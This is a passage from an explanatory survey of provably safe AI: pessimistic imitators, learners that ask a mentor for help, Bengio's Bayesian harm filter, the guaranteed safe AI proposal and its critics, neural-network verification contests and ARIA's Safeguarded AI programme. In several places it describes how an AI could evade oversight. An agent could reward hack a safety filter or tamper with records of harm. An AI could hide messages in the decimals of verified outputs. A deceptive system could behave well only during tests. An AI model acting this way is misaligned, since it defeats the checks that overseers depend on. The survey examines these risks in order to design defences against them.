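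A small group of neural networks could represent the set of plausible hypotheses, and the learner would ask for help when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on KL limits, call this a possible step forward but hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe could occur. Networks trained on the same data may all overlook the same possibility and therefore agree in cases where the learner should ask for help.

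A practical version of the pessimistic imitator would be valuable. The 2024 paper proves that if the true hypothesis is in the imitator's set, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. An ordinary imitator does not offer this guarantee. However, if the hypotheses disagree enough, there may be no policy that meets the limit, so the system must be allowed to do nothing or ask for help.

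### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, uses no hypotheses about the world. The learner tries to maximize its probability of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe. It never observes this probability and learns only from a mentor's actions.

They first proved that a mentor alone is not enough. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds can learn about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so its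 chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. More generally, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1 for any learner whose questions become rare.

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, which rules out patternless sections. And what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

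$$\bigl|\mu(x,\,m(x))-\mu(x,\,m(x'))\bigr| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the action the mentor would take there. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions from occasional random questions. It acts on a prediction only if it has already asked about a similar situation and the mentor took the same action there. Otherwise, it asks. The random questions make mistakes rare and the similarity check keeps each one small, so the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as $T$ grows. The learner doesn't need to know $L$, but it needs a reliable way to tell how similar two situations are.

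In the 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues, the bounds on both the extra risk and the share of rounds with a question shrink roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The bounds therefore shrink much more slowly when $n$ is large. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Measurements per situation | Share of rounds with a question, after a million rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
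|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |

A camera image has thousands of measurements. The theorem could help there only if a much shorter description preserved everything relevant to safety.

Plaut and colleagues also prove in the 2025 paper that a learner of this kind can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with traps and infinitely many possible situations. They know of no earlier result like it. The reward result follows from the safety guarantee. The learner never sees the risks, so its behavior cannot depend on them, and the safety guarantee must hold for every way of assigning risks that satisfies the assumptions. A learner can meet that requirement only by acting so much like the mentor that it earns nearly the same reward. Unlike Kosoy's learner, it has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor.

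Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical, and help sometimes comes too late. In a 2026 conference paper, Liaw and Plaut therefore let the learner abstain instead of asking for help. The learner gets no feedback when it abstains, so it has to experiment. It does so only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops wherever the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. The distance grows with the planned number of rounds, since larger early losses are acceptable in a longer run.

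### A bound on the probability of harm

A pessimistic predictor can also filter another system's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a predictor that uses many theories of the world to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. They suggest it as a possible verifier for the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

The predictor uses the same rule as the imitator to decide which theories to keep, then takes the highest estimate of harm among them. Suppose three theories of how the boiler works have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Under these theories, the chance that more heat causes an explosion is 1%, 4% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is 4.7%. With α = 0.1, the predictor discards the third theory and estimates 4%, so in this case the "pessimistic" predictor is less cautious than the weighted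 average.

The theorem requires a smaller α. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate. If the theories started equally likely and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.017. The third theory then stays in the set, and the estimate is 60%. A filter that blocks anything above 5% would block this action, even though the third theory is probably wrong.

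Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated machine with ten actions. Good actions earned more, but the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The setup imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a filter with a very small α rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that used the plain average.

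The bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed, mostly because the filter overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, a filter with a large α usually underestimated it. How often the bound holds overall is therefore a poor measure of safety, because safety depends on the estimates for dangerous actions.

An agent might also interfere with the records of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" make identical predictions until the recording fails, so past data cannot show which is correct. With a small enough α, the predictor keeps both theories. If tampering itself counts as harm, the filter can then block the first attempt.

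### LawZero and Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop AI along these lines. Its central project is Scientist AI. As Bengio and others described it earlier that year, one part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It could help with research, or estimate the risk of an AI agent's next action and block it if the risk is too high.

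That description was a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues' paper on the harm bound describes the problems that remain to be solved. They would train neural networks to estimate the probabilities of theories, since exact calculation is impossible. They also need a quick way to find the most alarming theory that is still plausible. The theories must cover only part of the world, because a complete one would be too large to use. The system also has to interpret descriptions of harm in ordinary language and avoid blocking too many harmless actions.

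The hardest problem may be that a trained predictor makes mistakes. The theorem applies to exact probabilities, not a network's estimates, so an agent that proposes actions could reward hack the safety filter by learning which unsafe actions the network rates as safe.

### Permission requests in deployed agents

Many AI agents already ask for help in a simpler way. A coding agent may wait for the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command, usually because a fixed rule requires approval for that type of action. It may also ask a question because the model judges that it needs an answer.

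Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. A month earlier, it had found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

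The approval rate may be high because most requests are harmless, but people who approve almost everything are likely to read less carefully. The 7% rejection rate does not measure how many dangerous requests they missed. Anthropic has also cut permission requests by 84% in internal use by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach.

None of the bounds on asking for help applies to these agents, because their developers have neither a list of hypotheses known to contain the truth nor a proven measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. In the theorems, the learner rarely asks questions once it has learned enough from the mentor, whereas these agents rarely ask for permission when users switch the requests off or a sandbox makes them unnecessary.

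In the theorems, the mentor also chooses the action, whereas a user who gets a permission request judges an action that the agent has chosen. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. For example, a programmer who would never write a command that deletes a company's backups may still approve one inside a long script after dozens of other requests that afternoon.

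## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful AI systems should have to supply mathematical proofs of how they will behave, so that people do not have to guess. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation. No system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, so people could rely on a proof even from an AI they do not trust.

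The idea extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis. In this approach, a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the hardware of computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to carry out only instructions that come with a proof of safety. They proposed securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI.

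Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the programs in use would not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. Tegmark gave an example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers, software converted what it had learned into Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Addition is an easy case because everyone agrees on the right answer. He and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalize, and suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer.

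### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Several researchers at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 noticed that their plans had a common structure, according to Ben Goldhaber in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out that structure. Its 17 authors include Goldhaber, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro.

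Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to be able to state risks the way civil engineers do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The researchers argue that testing alone cannot support such estimates for AI, because testers may miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only during tests.

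Suppose an AI system runs part of a small power grid. Every 15 minutes it sets the output of a gas plant in a town. The rest of the town's electricity arrives over a line that overheats above 80 megawatts. A guaranteed safe version of this system needs three things besides the AI:

- **A world model.** Over the next 15 minutes, demand will be within 10 megawatts of the forecast, and the plant will produce within 2 megawatts of its setting. The line supplies the difference.
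- **A safety specification.** The line never carries more than 80 megawatts.
- **A verifier.** It checks a proof that the proposed setting satisfies the specification in every case the model allows.

Forecast demand is 100 megawatts. Imported power is cheap, so the AI proposes running the plant at 25, which would put about 75 megawatts on the line. In the worst case, demand is 110 and the plant produces 23, which leaves 87 for the line, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI then proposes 35, which would put 110 − 33 = 77 megawatts on the line in the worst case, and the verifier accepts it. If the AI finds no acceptable setting in time, a simple backup controller takes over.

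The verifier can also check a whole controller before anyone installs it. For example, a controller might follow the rule "set the plant 65 megawatts below the forecast". Demand can exceed the forecast by at most 10 megawatts and the plant can fall short by at most 2, so the line never carries more than 65 + 10 + 2 = 77 megawatts. This proof covers every forecast, as long as the plant can follow the rule.

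The paper's formal definition allows for probabilities. A specification ψ gives each policy π and world model $m$ a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the line overheats within a year. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system passes if the result is within a permitted range, for instance

$$\psi(\pi,m) \le 0.000001$$

The world model may also leave some probabilities unspecified. The one above gives only a range for demand, which is useful when nobody knows how likely each value is.

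The verifier in this example does not examine the AI's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may be easier to understand than the system that acts in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### The graded levels

For each part, the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are independent, so level 3 on one does not correspond to level 3 on another.

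| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
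| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
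| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 includes ordinary formal proofs, which people do not have to understand because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. Where no proof is possible, the paper also allows weaker bounds, such as a Bayesian estimate of the probability of harm.

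One system can mix levels. For the grid, engineers could derive the line's behavior from physics (level 4) but would have to use an audited statistical model of demand (level 3), because demand depends on people. The specification is also at level 3. The example is therefore readily achievable, and it avoids the two hardest items in the table, a comprehensive specification and a model of everything an AI might affect.

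### The arithmetic of model error

Suppose engineers prove that, according to the model, the chance of the line overheating this year is at most one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The proof provides no information about that case, so the overall bound has to assume the worst:

$$P(\text{overheating}) \;\le\; 0.99\times 0.000001 + 0.01\times 1 \;=\; 0.01000099$$

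The bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the one-in-a-million figure in the proof. If the engineers improve the proof's figure to one in a billion, the bound is still about 1%. If they halve the chance that the model is wrong, the bound falls to about 0.5%. Beyond a certain point, then, better proofs barely lower the bound, and further safety gains have to come from a better model.

The true risk may be much lower, because many model errors do no harm. If only one in ten leads to an overload, the risk is about 0.1%. But counting on this would be unwise with an AI that searches hard for cheap plans. Some plans look cheap and safe only because of errors in the model, and a strong search tends to find those plans, just as it finds answers that a reward model scores too highly.

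Dalrymple and colleagues extend the calculation to long periods. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a proved specification holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The grid's AI makes 96 decisions a day. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 99% for a day but only 3% for a year. For 99% over a year, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 1 in 3.5 million. To show this with 95% confidence from operating records alone, the engineers would need nearly 300 years without a model error. Knowledge of physics can replace much of this evidence, but then the value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the engineers' judgment rather than on the proof.

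The paper suggests several ways to reduce the problem. Allowing for a wider range of demand makes the model less likely to be wrong, but the plant has to run harder. Operators can also approve a controller for a limited period and require a new proof when it ends. This makes each proof easier, but if every proof uses the same flawed model, the flaw remains.

Run-time monitoring probably helps more. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to the backup controller if they disagree. Suppose demand rises slowly to 113 megawatts with the plant set to 35. The model has failed, because it allows demand only up to 110, but the load on the line is at most 80, so the backup controller may still have time to act. If a factory starts up and demand jumps to 120, the load could reach 87 before the monitor reacts. Monitoring therefore works best when things go wrong gradually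 and a safe fallback exists.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes run-time monitoring but has said it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee explicitly holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor tests whether it is. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests a chance of failure of one in a million rather than one in a hundred.

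### Modelling the physical and social world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the most detailed case that the models will not be good enough. Dickson points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods but do not guarantee that a car won't crash.

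Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably makes nothing harmful. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data on the starting state would also be scarce, since a years-long project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimated that such a machine would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objected that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

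Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered these and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, the claim that electricity demand will be below 110 megawatts is true whether demand turns out to be 92 or 108, and establishing it doesn't require simulating every appliance in town. For DNA, she suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

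This is a good answer to the claim that safety requires simulating whole bodies, but it covers only infection. Dickson had also mentioned sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, and those don't need a viral protein to get in. Omohundro's reply, in a comment on Ammann's post, is more modest and more convincing. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine cannot make anything else. That seems feasible, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe without any help from the proof.

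One of Dalrymple and colleagues' two broader arguments is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a guarantee requires a model that is right about every plan the verifier might approve. An attacker's model only has to be right about one plan, and the attacker can try again after a failure.

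The other argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is useful because people can examine and monitor explicit assumptions. But by the arithmetic above, a proof improves the overall bound only if the model is considerably more reliable than the assumptions behind ordinary tests. That is plausible for a model of power lines, because engineers understand the physics well, but much less plausible for a model of public opinion.

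Ammann accepts a limit of this kind. She says the approach suits areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles without experiments, since no existing model would cover what they might do.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Even a perfect world model is of little use without a specification that captures what people care about. Dickson asks how anyone would specify that a chatbot never misinforms. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its replies will end up. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, went further and argued that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty.

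The 2024 paper concedes much of this. It discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice and concludes that this rule would need a very detailed world model. The alternative is to forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. The paper also notes that a system could game a rough substitute for "harm", just as it can game a proxy reward.

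The grid has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the AI can also disconnect customers, it could keep the line below 80 megawatts by cutting off a hospital, and that action would still pass verification. The engineers can add a rule about hospitals only if they think of it. The team using SafeOpt thought of its missing rule only after its drone had crashed.

In response, Ammann proposes that engineers list the states a particular system must not enter, which requires less specification than writing down human values. AI tools can help by generating surprising examples that the current rules would permit, which might well have caught the hospital case. She also proposes what amounts to a shield with a backup controller, so that each proof has to cover only the AI's next step or two. Her approach still requires someone to decide which states count as safe.

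Ammann agrees with the critics that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, because people can use language to talk about anything. This concession is important because most people use AI through chatbots and the agents built on them.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the program that actually runs.

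The best public evidence comes from an annual competition in which tools try to prove properties of neural networks or find counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows some of the 2026 problems.

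| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable from a given range of states |
| Power grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Small changes in demand do not lead to large violations of the grid's limits |
| Aircraft maintenance predictor | 60,000–262,000 | Small sensor changes have small effects, and estimates move in the expected direction |
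| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing anything from one to all 150,528 pixel values does not change the label |

The organizers set these problems. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores nothing if it runs out of time. The heavy penalty is sensible because a verifier that approves false claims is worse than no verifier.

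The grid planner is close to the running example. One part of the network predicts how to run the generators, and another calculates how far the result would violate the limits on power balance, line load, generator output and voltage. A tool then tries to prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for every demand close to a known case. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore has much less force for small networks with a narrow job, and many industrial controllers are small.

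It still holds for language models, most of which are transformers. The designers of the competition's transformers kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep to make verification manageable. These transformers label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is more than 90,000 times as large. VGG-16 is much bigger than the competition's transformers, but the property to be proved is that its label stays the same under small changes to particular photographs, which does not show that the label is right.

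The competition also confirms the worry about rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, and that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software runs the network. They tightened the rules for 2026, but say this cannot settle such cases for every implementation. The drone problem also has a gap between model and reality, because its designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates it. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation.

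Ammann largely agrees that big networks are intractable, but replies that the proposal never needed proofs about them. It needs only a verifier that checks each output, however large and opaque the AI is. This is the strongest of the replies, and the gas plant shows why it works, because checking that 110 − 33 ≤ 80 requires no knowledge of what produced the number.

Checking outputs still lets the AI choose among all the plans that pass. If it may set the plant to 35.01 or 35.02 megawatts, it can hide a message in the decimals. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one, for example the single cheapest safe setting. The AI can then only supply the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit per decision. At 96 decisions a day, that still allows up to about 35,000 bits a year, but to send that many the AI would have to withhold about half of its answers,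 which would be hard to overlook.

### Why users might choose an unverified system

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He also doubts that people will settle for AI that only answers formal questions. He argues that someone will ask such a tool which action is best, connect the answer to a robot, and turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop.

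In the grid example, running the plant at the more cautious 35 megawatts instead of 25 means buying 10 more megawatts of expensive local power. If that power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the difference is about $2.6 million a year. An operator without a verifier can save this money as long as demand stays near the forecast.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the cost of verification should fall, because developers can reuse a world model and a specification for each new AI, whereas they must repeat thorough testing every time. Reuse would reduce the cost of building the system but not the $2.6 million. They also want developers of sufficiently risky systems to have to show that those systems are safe. Tegmark would go further and make it illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it already is to release drugs without them. Such a law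 would remove the competitive problem, but no developer of a general-purpose chatbot could currently comply with it.

Dickson sees a practical obstacle to enforcement, which is that a customer who receives a proof can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in the room, let alone a chatbot accessed over the internet. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson expects that inspectors would also need continuous access to the equipment and source code, which AI companies are unlikely to grant.

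In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates switch between two versions of the proposal. They talk about closed, well-understood systems when discussing feasibility, and about the urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI when discussing importance. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair to an idea less than a year old, but the complaint about the two versions is largely justified. A verified controller for the gas plant would be valuable, but it would not make a general-purpose agent elsewhere safer.

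Ammann's best response is that protecting enough narrow systems would limit the damage such an agent could do. If power grids, water supplies and laboratory equipment ran on verified software and hardware, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to cause a disaster. This depends on writing specifications and proofs at scale. Dickson accepted that AI would help with the proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck. That makes software the natural place to start, because a program's code is already a nearly complete description of what it does.

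## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and the move to verified software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, set out in 2024 to build a working example of guaranteed safe AI. It committed £59 million over four years and put David Dalrymple, lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, in charge (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024). By mid-2026 ARIA had shelved its planned second round of trials on systems such as power grids and turned to proofs about software.

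### The gatekeeper plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that predicts the real-world effects of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. To build one, human experts and existing AI models would write a world model and a safety specification for a particular job, such as balancing a power grid. Developers would retrain a powerful model to do the job in a form that is easy to verify, and other models would search for a proof that the chance of serious harm stays below a set limit.

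Dalrymple took this approach because tests can show that a model is dangerous but give little evidence that it is safe. Users can phrase requests in ways nobody tested or build the model into larger programs. The Next Web (2024) reported the same criticism of the big AI companies, whose methods "rely on finite samples".

The programme had three areas, and each was supposed to answer a common objection.

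| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of, say, an epidemic |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI could not compete economically | A trained controller that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation |
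| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organization that runs such a system in everyday operation |

ARIA chose power grids as an example partly because the savings could be large. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so a 1% improvement would save £70 million a year.

The demonstration was also meant to make an international agreement possible. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to examine when countries and companies would rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In the model, this depends on how many years the research takes and what share of unrestricted AI's profit the restricted kind can earn in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, which would make an agreement unattractive to everyone. A successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and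 it would then be rational for each country or company to join as long as the others did too.

If powerful AI arrived and spread within a few years, the plan's 13-year research path would be too slow to support an agreement, however good the mathematics was.

### Two cancellations and a new thesis

ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning area first. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had intended to give £18 million to a single nonprofit, and had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In an interview of November 28, 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why nobody would get the £18 million. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Many of the abilities it would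 have developed were likely to "come online soon by default". When Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably select no team, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications, but let the first-round projects, on subjects such as energy networks and clinical trials, run to their planned end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new thesis with only two areas, tools and applications. The £18 million went to the tools, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

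ARIA's documents give three reasons for all this:

- **AI advanced faster than planned.** General-purpose models were learning to do what the machine-learning team would have trained special ones to do.
- **Agreement became less likely.** Ammann no longer expected a timely international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, and moved the emphasis to making society more resilient.
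- **Dangerous AI became openly available.** The applications area was supposed to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open-ended chatbot. On the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency says that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

The third reason weakens the original idea the most. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to go through it. If anyone can get an equally capable model without a gatekeeper, even a perfect gatekeeper at the power company won't stop an attacker who uses that model.

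None of these reasons is that the mathematics failed, and ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged". But ARIA is not a neutral source on its own change of plan, and the cancelled work would have tested two of the three objections in the table. Nobody in the programme got the chance to show that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one on a task of realistic size, or that a company would keep using it. Those questions are about as open as they were in 2024.

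Dalrymple's prediction that abilities would arrive by default has held up fairly well for proofs about software. It is harder to judge for controllers of physical systems, where a better general-purpose model still needs a world model that people have reason to trust.

### Results of the early phases

Most of what the first phases produced is groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. The projects include work on certificates for the behavior of random systems and on logics for describing neural networks. One of the closed projects was "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Vanessa Kosoy, who had developed delegative reinforcement learning. The theory teams were supposed to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

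A larger sum went to software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams of developers. Some would build the platform on which AI systems write and check proofs, and others would build its user interface. Under Ammann's thesis, the platform should work rather like a shared database where an AI agent must supply a proof to save certain changes. A stored theorem is then true as long as the proof checker and its basic axioms are sound. Many agents could search for proofs in parallel, and the platform would keep their failed attempts as well as their successful ones.

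The thesis also includes plans for neural networks that find certificates. For example, a network can learn a Lyapunov function when a system is too complicated for people to write one by hand. A separate program then checks that the function has the required properties.

On the applications side, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had received funding by April 2025. One of them, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains and identified the most promising uses for a safeguarded system. In late 2026 it was still working with companies to build and test such systems. This work is useful preparation, but it does not yet show whether a gatekeeper works.

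### Why code suits proof

Suppose a server copies each incoming message into a 64-byte storage space, where each byte holds one character. Every message begins with its own length, $n$. If the server copies $n$ characters without checking that they fit, an attacker can send 500 characters and overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. Attackers have taken over many machines this way.

The programmers add a line that rejects any message with $n$ above 64. The server writes to positions 0 to $n-1$, so the last position it can now reach is 63, which is the last one in the space. This argument covers every possible message, while testing them all would be infeasible because there are about $10^{154}$ different messages of 64 characters.

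The proof about the server also needs no forecast, because it depends on what a few lines of code do, and the code can be read. The proof about the gas plant depended on how much electricity a town would use. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes the same point about attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires". Such an attack works by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend, so a proof that the program never leaves its intended states rules the attack out.

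The proof about the server still depends on a world model of sorts, though a small one. It assumes that the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) works correctly, and that the chip carries out those instructions as its manual describes. Either assumption can fail. ARIA notes that correct code can become vulnerable in translation, and that chip manuals are often hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Engineers can remove these assumptions one at a time by extending the proof to cover the compiler and eventually the chip's design, but nobody can extend a proof about electricity demand to cover every customer's decisions.

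ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the kind that proofs could stop. It excludes the many attacks that don't exploit code, such as tricking an employee, taking advantage of a misconfigured system, tampering with a supplier or measuring a chip's physical emissions.

### A kernel and a helicopter

Engineers had shown well before ARIA's programme that proofs can secure real software. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers proved that the code meets a detailed specification. ARIA puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person a year. A million lines would take about 2,900 person-years at that rate, and ARIA adds that large systems have tended to be harder to verify than their size suggests. CompCert, a verified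 compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

From 2012 to 2017, the US military's research agency DARPA tested the approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS. Its teams built verified software components, including seL4, into systems such as a crewed helicopter. Expert red teams attacked the software and could not break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive.

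Few methods in this field have faced a comparable test. SafeOpt's drone and SOOPER's race car ran on real hardware, but nobody was trying to make them fail. A failed attack does not prove that a system is secure, since the red teams may have lacked time or ideas. HACMS also dealt with hacking, so its result is little evidence of whether a helicopter's controls respond well in a storm. For that, the engineers would again need a model of the world.

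Despite this success, proofs remained a specialist's tool, mainly because so few people could write them and it took so long.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding a proof takes many attempts, most of which fail. AI models reduced the human work involved because they can make these attempts themselves, and a proof checker rejects the ones that fail.

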